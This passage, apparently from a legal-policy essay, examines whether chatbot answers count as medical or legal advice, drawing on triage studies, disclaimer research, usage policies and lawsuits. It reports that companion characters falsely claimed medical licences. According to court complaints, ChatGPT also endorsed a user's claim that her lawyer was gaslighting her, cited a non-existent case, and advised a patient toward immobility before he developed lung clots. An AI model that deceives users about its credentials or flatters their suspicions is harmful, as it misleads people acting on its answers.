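Calling an answer "information" leaves the user to decide what it means for them. The largest test of how well people do this is a randomised trial from the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

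Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, including a sudden brain bleed, gallstones and a common cold. For each, they agreed which of five options was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions a person in each scenario should consider.

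The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants each worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

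Working alone from the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users but was more likely to name a relevant condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 percent of the control group did.

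A relevant condition came up in about 69 percent of the conversations, compared with 95 percent when the models were given the whole scenario. Part of the reason is that users left things out. Of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

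Users also left some correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and today's much stronger models may ask better questions, which would address the first problem. But the researchers also tried to predict how people would do from exam questions and from conversations with simulated patients, and neither method worked. A newer model's exam score is therefore weak evidence of how much its users would improve. The researchers did not vary any disclaimer, but their results bear on the idea behind the label, that a person who has the information can work out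 what to do with it.

### Warnings attached to AI answers

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with first-person doubt, as in the title, people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal wording "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that might have been due to chance.

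In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer, which is closer to a company's standing notice, and two other ways of discouraging blind trust in AI. They gave 400 people logic questions and estimation tasks with AI help. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers, but they generally got no better at judging when to rely on it, because they also became warier of its right answers.

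If a notice makes people ignore a chatbot that has correctly told them to call an ambulance, it protects the company but harms the user. A warning on every answer cannot prevent this, because it does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. Expressing doubt about particular answers can help, provided the model is less sure when it is wrong.

### Real decisions, and the case for a plain warning

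Most of these experiments used imaginary problems. The Oxford participants earned £2.25 and had every symptom written out for them. Real patients have to notice their symptoms and may be frightened, but they can also feel how bad a headache is and go back to the chatbot an hour later, so they could do better or worse than the participants did. Someone facing eviction has a deadline and perhaps nobody else to ask, and may act on an answer that a survey participant would rate 4 out of 9. In the British savings trial, 22 percent of people chose to invest, but the choice involved no real money. People may read more carefully when the savings are their own, though the investors in RAND's survey had real accounts and were still confused.

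Firms can reasonably reply that adults can read a plain warning and decide for themselves. Brokers told RAND that customers rarely read disclosures, however carefully the firm writes them, and that investors should accept some responsibility for their decisions. The law generally holds people to contracts they did not read. Removing the service also has a downside, since people in the British trial found the bank's suggestion clearer and more supportive than guidance that suggested nothing. Some people do use information well, as the Oxford control group did with search engines and health service pages.

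The reply is strongest where the warning is hard to miss and the customer can act on it. One such warning is "We earn a commission if you buy this," since the customer can ask someone who earns none. The reply is weaker where customers have reason to trust the speaker. One interviewee at a financial firm acknowledged to RAND that clients will sign whatever a trusted adviser asks them to sign.

The case for relying on a label is weakest for notices like the one Schneiders and colleagues saw on ChatGPT in August 2024, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." If a chatbot suggests two conditions, a user can understand every word of that notice and still not know which one to check, and the Oxford participants were poor at making that choice. A warning such as "if the headache came on suddenly, call an ambulance" gives the user a fact to check and an action to take. But it also starts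 to tailor the answer to one person's symptoms, so the more useful the warning, the harder it is to call the answer general information.

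## What AI companies say about advice, and what tests of their systems find

AI companies publish many statements about advice, the shortest of which is the one-line notice under ChatGPT's chat box. They set conditions for customers in their terms of use and usage policies, and they use launch announcements to tell the public what a product is good for. A court applying a label test would start with these documents. Under a functional test the chatbots' answers matter more, and researchers and journalists have collected thousands of them.

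### OpenAI's clause on licensed advice

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), revised on October 29, barred customers from using its services to give "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The wording closely follows the distinction courts draw between personalised advice and general information.

Headlines such as CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* suggested that the chatbot would stop answering such questions. OpenAI told CTV that this was "not a new change to our terms" and that ChatGPT would keep helping people understand legal and health information. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the revision was essentially an attempt to limit liability and that it expected the tools to work as before. When FindLaw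 asked ChatGPT for a contract between a writer and an agent, the chatbot drafted one and noted that it was a "general template" and that a lawyer should check the local requirements.

The clause therefore changed little about what ChatGPT did. It also put the obligation on the customer, because the policy governs "your use of OpenAI services". Read literally, the 2025 clause meant that the tenant who missed an eviction hearing and asked a chatbot for a motion had broken OpenAI's rules, while OpenAI, whose model had drafted the motion, had broken none. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* thought users had some responsibility to understand that "the machine is not your mother, your mechanic" or their doctor. That is reasonable, but people in Schneiders and colleagues' experiment who knew they were reading ChatGPT's legal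 answers were still willing to act on them.

OpenAI has since narrowed the clause. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. Customers also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. The tenant no longer breaks the rule by asking, but a startup would break it by using OpenAI's model to build a tool that advises people on their evictions without involving a lawyer.

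This is a fairer rule, because a startup can hire a lawyer and the tenant usually can't. But the policy covers only OpenAI's customers, although OpenAI also builds an AI tool and offers it to others. OpenAI has now accepted in writing that an AI tool can provide advice of the kind that requires a licence, which is awkward because it has argued in court that ChatGPT is just a tool.

Both versions require human review when a customer automates high-stakes decisions in areas including medicine, law and insurance, but neither defines review. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, and an insurer that did the same could argue that it had complied.

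### Rules that bind the customer

Other companies also write their restrictions for customers. Anthropic's usage policy, revised in 2025, is the closest to OpenAI's current one. If a business uses Claude to give consumers advice on matters such as health, law or finance, it must have a qualified professional review the advice first and must disclose its use of AI. Google has told people not to rely on Gemini's answers as medical, legal or financial advice. Character.AI displays prominent labels warning that whatever its characters say is fiction, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026).

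| Text | What it forbids | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policy, October 2025 | Tailored advice that requires a licence, with no professional involved | Anyone who uses OpenAI's services |
| OpenAI usage policy, November 2026 | Building or offering tools that give others such advice, with no professional involved | Customers who build or offer AI tools |
| Anthropic usage policy, 2025 | Advice to consumers in high-risk fields that no qualified professional has reviewed | Businesses that use Claude to advise consumers |
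| Google generative AI policy, 2024 | Misleading claims of expertise in health, finance or law, made to deceive | Anyone who uses Google's AI |
| Character.AI terms | Characters that give medical advice | Users who create characters |

In all five, the company restricts its customers and makes no promise about its own chatbot's answers. OpenAI cannot see whether a startup has a lawyer on its staff, so it makes sense for it to set a condition and withdraw access from customers who break it. The same approach makes less sense for the chatbot itself, because the company controls the chatbot's behaviour far better than any user does.

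The terms also shift the risk of a wrong answer to users. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a comparison of ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, found that both companies disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers. North Carolina does not let LegalZoom disclaim liability for its documents in this way.

### ChatGPT Health and the marketing of expertise

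OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, at first for a small group of users. It is a separate area of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records, Apple Health data and fitness apps so that answers can use that information. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) suggests questions such as "How's my cholesterol trending?" and offers "advice on how to approach your diet and workout routine". The announcement also says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and is meant to support medical care, not replace it.

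The personalisation is the selling point. If a bank drew on a customer's accounts in this way to recommend a fund, Australian law would class the recommendation as personal advice, whatever the bank had said beforehand. OpenAI can fairly answer that explaining a cholesterol result in plain language is not diagnosing a disease. But it also worked with doctors on "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Deciding how soon a patient needs care is triage, which nurses or doctors do in hospitals.

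The company also gives people reasons to trust the answers. According to the announcement, more than 260 doctors who have practised in 60 countries had commented on the model's answers over 600,000 times. OpenAI evaluates the model with HealthBench, a test it created with doctors' help. It said over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Digital Health Insights reported about 40 million a day for ChatGPT Health alone, but that figure more likely describes ChatGPT as a whole, since ChatGPT Health opened with a waiting list. Other figures in the same report support keeping the service easy to reach. About 70 percent of the health conversations took place outside clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week came from places over half an hour from a hospital.

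The marketing of AI's legal abilities has followed a similar pattern. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. The researcher Eric Martínez later estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on essays. Either result is impressive for software, and newer models are far stronger, but an exam score is a strange thing to advertise for a product that customers are not supposed to rely on for legal advice. Parsons Technology had the same problem with the promises on the box of Quicken Family Lawyer.

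### Products with a professional behind them

A few companies have accepted professional responsibility for what their AI produces. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI system helps small businesses recover unpaid debts. The system drafts letters and court papers, and named solicitors are responsible for what it writes. The regulator noted that the system would not propose case law. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a state-approved pilot in which AI renews prescriptions for some long-term conditions. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the company arranged malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

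Both services do one narrow job, so a professional can check the system thoroughly before customers use it. That would be much harder for an assistant that answers questions about anything. Still, these companies sold automated help without denying that it was professional work.

OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, its terms for healthcare organisations, leaves responsibility with the customer. It says the service is no substitute for trained and licensed staff and disclaims liability for "any advice, course of treatment, diagnosis" that a patient receives. This is defensible where a doctor stands between the model and the patient, because the patient can sue the doctor, but someone using ChatGPT Health at home has no doctor in the conversation.

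### Models that stopped writing "I am not a doctor"

Companies can also put the label inside each answer, as a disclaimer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often language models included one. They collected 500 common online search questions, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025 they asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek each question three times. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it made clear that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

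GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2022, included a disclaimer in 26.3 percent of answers. The average was 12.4 percent for models from 2023, 7.5 percent for those from 2024 and 0.97 percent for those from 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. The researchers tested old and new models in the same weeks with the same questions, so the difference comes from the models. The 2022 figure is a weak baseline, though, because it is based on a single model.

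Answers to questions about medicines were the least likely to include a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor", with 2.5 percent doing so across all years. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 0.3 percent of its answers about medicines, compared with four out of five of its answers about mental health.

The researchers also asked models to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin, and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for each model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 27 percent of mammograms, 69 percent of X-rays and 26 percent of skin images, and averaging its rates with those of the other three 2025 models gives about 10 percent. The decline is still steep for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o included disclaimers for 11.7 percent of mammograms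 in May 2024 and none in November.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, by Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), seems at first to contradict this. In July 2025 they sent 227 real patient questions from online consultation sites to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. In 97 percent of the 908 answers, the model advised seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse. More urgent problems tended to get more urgent advice.

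The two studies disagree mostly because they counted different things. Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded sentences such as "I suggest you consult your physician", which made up most of what Reis and colleagues found. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the first study, but gave an explicit or urgent referral in 89 percent of its answers in the second. The questions also differed, since everyone in the second study had an undiagnosed problem. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, though its ratings agreed moderately well with those of two doctors.

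The disclaimer "I am not a doctor" describes the speaker and supports the label "information, not advice". "You should see a doctor this week" is a judgment about one person's symptoms, like those family doctors make every day when they refer patients to specialists. If models have replaced such disclaimers with recommendations like this, their answers have probably become more useful, but also harder to distinguish from medical advice.

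Disclaimer rates also vary widely with the subject and the test. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave disclaimers in all their answers to 25 written questions about back pain, but in none of their answers to five questions with images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports disclaimers in 96.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. Some newer models, then, do still give disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues tested models through the companies' programming interfaces, where a notice on the ChatGPT website does not appear. A company can leave warnings out of individual answers and still point to the one at the bottom of the page.

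### Companion chatbots with false licence numbers

Some chatbots went further and claimed to be doctors. White, reporting for Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom in Pennsylvania, compiled a list of ten popular companion and role-play chatbots. White chose a ready-made doctor character or typed a description to create one, then described invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis and the character's credentials. In June 2026, White reported that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI had each given a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

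Some of the five cases are more serious than others. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 1,300 followers, claimed five years of practice and gave the licence number "12345". A Replika character first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Someone who finds Dr. Jenna on a popular site has less reason to be sure that the doctor is invented than someone who made up the doctor themselves, although a number like "12345" ought to raise doubts.

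Two of the five companies replied, and both pointed to the purpose of their products. Replika wrote that it "is not a medical triage service and has never offered itself as one". Kindroid called its product "entertainment and creative exploration". It said the model writes whatever suits the role, so it invents a licence number just as it would invent a patient's history.

Kindroid's account of the technology is accurate, and it is a good reason not to treat the licence number as a deliberate lie by the company. But the same account applies to the diagnosis, which the model also writes to suit the role. It is also a weak defence against rules on holding oneself out as a professional. The companies could stop their characters from inventing licence numbers and still offer role-play, just as a novelist can write about a doctor without printing a real-looking licence.

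Jennifer Kraschnewski, a doctor at Penn State, told White she doubted that disclaimers get through to users. She had co-written a study, published in May, in which doctors judged common language models' diagnoses accurate about 76 percent of the time. She put the error rate at more than double an average doctor's.

The Spotlight PA test was small and the reporter was trying to get a false claim, so it shows that these products can make one, not how often ordinary users encounter one. It is better evidence of how companies differ, because the three largest assistants did not claim a licence when given similar prompts. Language models therefore don't inevitably produce false licence numbers.

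### Legal and financial answers

In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about subjects including money, law, health and travel. Its experts scored the answers, and overall marks ranged from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64. One question asked how to invest a yearly allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error, and a saver who followed their answers could have broken the tax rules.

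The ISA question is a good test of personalised advice because the error was in the facts the customer supplied. A human adviser with a duty of care should catch it. A magazine article on ISAs could not have corrected the customer either, but it would have had to state the correct limit, and the reader might have noticed the mistake.

Lawyers' tools have had similar trouble. In 2024 a Stanford team tested research products that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to law firms on more than 200 legal questions. Between 17 and 33 percent of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. Those products ran on models that are now several generations old, so the error rates are a poor guide to today's versions. But lawyers can still look up the cases before they use an answer, and their clients have a claim against them if they don't. Most tenants still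 can't check the cases and have no such claim.

### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

The largest independent test of a consumer AI health product ran from January 9 to 11, 2026, within days of the launch of ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues submitted 960 messages through the product's website, which was running a version of GPT-5 mini, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The team, most of them at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

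Every message asked for one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had used published guidelines to agree on the correct answers. In half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

In the cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did best when the urgency was intermediate. It was right 93 percent of the time for patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77 percent for those who needed one within two days. It told 83 of 128 patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. In 33 of 64 emergency messages, or 52 percent, it advised waiting to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

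The last figure made the headlines. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* overstated the result when it concluded that most of the time the product would not clearly send a person with an emergency to hospital. The 64 messages behind the figure covered only two illnesses, severe asthma attacks, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health got all 128 messages right. Across all 192 emergency messages the error rate was 17 percent. We can't tell from either rate how often real users with emergencies get the wrong advice, because that depends on which emergencies they have.

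Adding test results and examination findings raised overall accuracy from 55 to 78 percent, so a product that can personalise its advice using a user's records may well be safer than one that can't. But the added data also caused one alarming failure, in the case of a 27-year-old patient who wrote of having thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed its 988 crisis line banner in all 16 variants when the message gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also listed normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

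OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors. A spokesperson told Digital Health Insights that OpenAI built the tool for conversations in which users add details in reply to follow-up questions. The company also objected that an earlier critical study used an older version of ChatGPT, OPB reported in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

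Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of the first objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the Mount Sinai cases on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the same four emergency messages, the models under-triaged 17 percent of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50 percent when the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's own style and let the models answer freely, and 21 percent when they kept the rewritten messages but required a one-letter answer.

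Much of that variation comes from converting free-text answers into grades. Every free-text answer counted as an error was graded as "24 to 48 hours", but many of them advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the models' answers, without knowing how the grading models had scored them, rated 20 of 23 as safe. The doctor also did not share the Mount Sinai team's view that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

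This weakens the 52 percent figure a good deal, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use the product, which was unavailable in Australia, and most of the models they tested were larger than the one behind it. They also did not examine the crisis banner. Chatbots did better in a small British comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, where ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies and the National Health Service's own online symptom checker missed one.

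Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their test, because patients leave out symptoms. Many users in the Oxford trial described only part of the problem, which supports that view. OpenAI expects real conversations to go better, because patients can answer the model's follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37 percent of free-text answers contained a question for the patient, and 60 percent made the advice depend on something the patient would have to check or report. They call for a test with scripted patient replies, so that researchers can score the advice at the end of a conversation.

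If OpenAI is right, that is good for patients but a problem for how the company describes its product. A chatbot that asks a patient about blood sugar and breathing, then changes its recommendation based on the answers, is doing what Florida forbade Marilyn Brumbaugh to do with divorce papers. It is also much more like a triage nurse on the telephone than an article about asthma.

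## Lawsuits that call AI advice unlicensed practice

In 2026 an insurer, a state medical board and a patient each sued an AI company, arguing that its chatbot had practised law or medicine without a licence. Two of the complaints follow one user over many months, which the tests of chatbots did not do. But the complaints give only one side's account, and the courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

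### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, which bought disability cover for its staff from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. The insurer began paying her in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and stopped in November 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled under the policy. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, accepting a payment and giving up all claims connected with the policy. The judge dismissed her case "with prejudice", so she could not bring it again.

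According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed in federal court in Chicago on March 4, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer a year after the settlement that she wanted to challenge it. He replied that he had made no errors and she could not reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said he was, and she dismissed her lawyers. It then drafted a motion to reopen the case on the grounds that her lawyers had pressed her into signing a blank signature page and that she had received the full agreement late.

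In February 2025 the judge refused Dela Torre's request, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Nippon says that by then she had filed 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and that she later added the company to a second lawsuit, where she filed 44 more motions and other requests. One filing cited a 2013 federal decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, but the volume and page she gave contain other cases. ChatGPT gave a summary with the same false citation when Nippon's side asked it about the decision.

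Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement (tortious interference with a contract), helped her misuse court procedure to harass the insurer (abuse of process), and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation, about what it says it spent on the litigation, and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asks the court to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois and from giving Dela Torre any more legal help.

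Nippon's own timeline weakens the first claim. Dela Torre had already told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the settlement when she asked ChatGPT about it, so the idea was hers. Nippon's claim about the volume of her filings is stronger. She had no legal training and said her hands were injured, so she could hardly have written dozens of motions without help.

Nippon bases its licensing claim on Illinois's Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s. Under the Act, "no person" may practise law without a licence, and a violation is contempt of court. Kalish thinks the state's 1917 ban on corporations providing legal services is the more obvious fit for a company accused of advising customers through a chatbot, but Nippon did not include it. The omission gives OpenAI more room to argue about the word "person".

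Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff for a licensing claim, because licensing rules exist mainly to protect clients and Nippon was opposing the person who got the advice. If ChatGPT did act as Dela Torre's lawyer, she has a grievance of her own, because she dismissed a human lawyer whose answer the judge later confirmed.

### "Not a person" and "access to justice"

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is "not a person" and works without legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. In the same filing OpenAI called ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid that advances access to justice". Kalish objects that the company praises a product that can write a whole brief but also describes it as a next-word generator that cannot advise anyone.

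Some products fit both descriptions. A law library, for example, has no legal skill, and it helps people who cannot afford a lawyer. But a library does not read one person's account of a settlement and draft a motion to undo it. OpenAI's point about skill also seems misplaced, because Illinois courts have asked whether a service requires legal knowledge or skill. Drafting a motion to reopen a federal case clearly does, however the software produces it. Judge Sanders reasoned similarly about Quicken Family Lawyer.

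The defence that ChatGPT is not a person is weak for a similar reason. Nippon has sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and the word "person" in Illinois statutes can include companies.

OpenAI has a better argument against the other two claims. To win on interference, Nippon has to prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally caused the breach. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent", because it predicts words from patterns in text. According to Kalish, Nippon replied that OpenAI itself had the intent, as shown by how it trained the model, and that the company knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. Nippon also cited OpenAI's description of its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, from the company's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

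That report is good evidence that OpenAI describes its models in terms of intention when it suits the subject, but it does little to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted an Illinois settlement to fail. Automatic monitoring of chats for abuse also does not show that an employee had read about the settlement. The licensing claim avoids this problem because the part of the Attorney Act that Nippon quotes does not mention intent.

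The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's terms. OpenAI says users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon answers that OpenAI did not forbid people to use ChatGPT for legal advice until October 29, 2025, after most of the events in the complaint. OpenAI had told CTV that the change in the October revision was not new. Kalish reported in October 2026 that the case was still pending.

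### Pennsylvania and a psychiatrist called Emilie

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids practising medicine without a licence and falsely claiming to have one. The state's medical board relied on the second ban when it sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, on May 1, 2026. *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, an essay from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, describes the case as apparently the first in which a state medical board has used such a law in court against a chatbot.

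The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a conversation between a state investigator in Harrisburg and a character named Emilie. He found the character by opening a free account and searching for "psychiatry". Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", and users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it said this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

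The character then claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration in Britain. Asked about Pennsylvania, it also claimed a licence there and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state. The investigator asked for some of these details, so the conversation doesn't show how often a user would see a licence number. But the character was already calling itself a doctor and offering an assessment before anyone mentioned Pennsylvania.

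The board does not have to prove that Emilie harmed anyone, because the Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof of injury. The board wants a court order, not money, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). In its defence, which Troutman quotes, Character Technologies says its characters "are fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers.

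The defence is reasonable for most of what the platform does, since someone playing a patient in a hospital drama is not deceived when another character claims to be a surgeon. It is weaker here, because the investigator described common symptoms of a real illness, and whether someone holds a Pennsylvania licence is a matter of fact. The disclaimer in the chat also contradicted what the character said. In the Quicken and Westpac cases, a notice at the start did not outweigh the personal treatment that followed.

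The company might also argue that a user wrote the character. The law firm Dechert describes Emilie as user-created. If the company relied on Section 230's protection for other people's posts, that could help it defend the words "Doctor of psychiatry". It would help much less with the licence number, which the company's own model generated.

The Petrie-Flom Center essay points out that companies can train their chatbots to stop claiming licences, and have good reasons to do so. Even if the state wins, a chatbot could hold the same conversation about depression without calling itself a doctor, and the board would have the harder task of proving that the conversation itself was medical practice. That could be difficult in mental health, where talking is often the treatment and there may be no appointment, clinic or separate fee to mark where support ends and therapy begins. Still, a user who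 knows that Emilie has no licence has a reason to ask someone else.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware, citing high costs and possible liability from lawsuits. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the company had faced several suits from families whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves.

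Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts governments enforcing their regulatory powers, as long as they are not collecting money. Pennsylvania asked only for an order, so its case can probably continue. The larger risk is that Character Technologies sells the platform before the court rules. An order against the company might not bind a buyer, and the state would then have to start again or persuade a court that the buyer had inherited the obligation.

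The attorneys general of many states, including Pennsylvania, raised this with the bankruptcy court two days after the filing. They wanted any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog post on their notice. They warned that a buyer could reverse the safety changes the company had made voluntarily. The states had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it filed. The notice is not a lawsuit, and it binds a buyer only if the court or the sale contract adopts its terms.

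The company said it had filed for bankruptcy "to engage in value-maximizing transactions", Bot Mutiny reported. If it sells the platform, the characters may still be available after the company that Pennsylvania sued no longer exists.

Of the attorneys general who signed the notice, only Kentucky's had sued the company by then. According to Health Law Advisor's *Emilie Is Not a Psychiatrist*, that suit, filed in January 2026, relies on consumer protection and privacy law rather than licensing law, and alleges that the platform is unsafe for children by design. Kentucky's case is wider than Pennsylvania's, because removing the false credentials would not resolve it.

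### Winters v. OpenAI

The petition doesn't show that anyone relied on Emilie's advice. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, says he relied on ChatGPT for months and nearly died. His account is in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, dated July 21, 2026 and addressed to a state court in San Francisco.

Winters began using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, in June 2024, mostly for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. He had spent years seeing doctors about pain and gut problems and felt they had dismissed him. When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test result in February 2025, ChatGPT asked whether the result was his own and offered to help with a treatment plan, then wrote a three-step plan with a diet and supplements.

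Winters alleges that the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. Sharma and colleagues and Reis and colleagues could not have detected this in their disclaimer studies, because they scored answers to separate questions. He also uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, and advised him to stay in a recliner and move as little as possible. It told him that his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had eight to ten more.

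On July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs put Winters in intensive care. Hours earlier he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it called this "very likely another minor piece of the long story". His lawyers say his doctors thought his long immobility had probably caused the clots.

The quotations come from saved chats, so a court can check them against the full record. That record may also contain warnings that Winters's lawyers left out. Causation is harder to prove. Winters already distrusted doctors, and OpenAI can argue that he might have stayed at home anyway. His lawyers answer that ChatGPT turned him against his family's advice to get medical care.

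Winters is seeking damages. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. He sues on eight grounds, including defective design, failure to warn and invasion of privacy. Only some depend on a licensing law.

### How a licensing law becomes a damages claim

A patient who wants compensation for unlicensed practice normally has to prove negligence, which means showing that a reasonably careful provider would have acted differently. Negligence per se shortens that proof by taking the standard of conduct from a statute. For example, if a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can point to the traffic law instead of proving what a careful driver would have done.

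California's version, in section 669 of its Evidence Code, presumes carelessness if four conditions hold. Winters has to show that:

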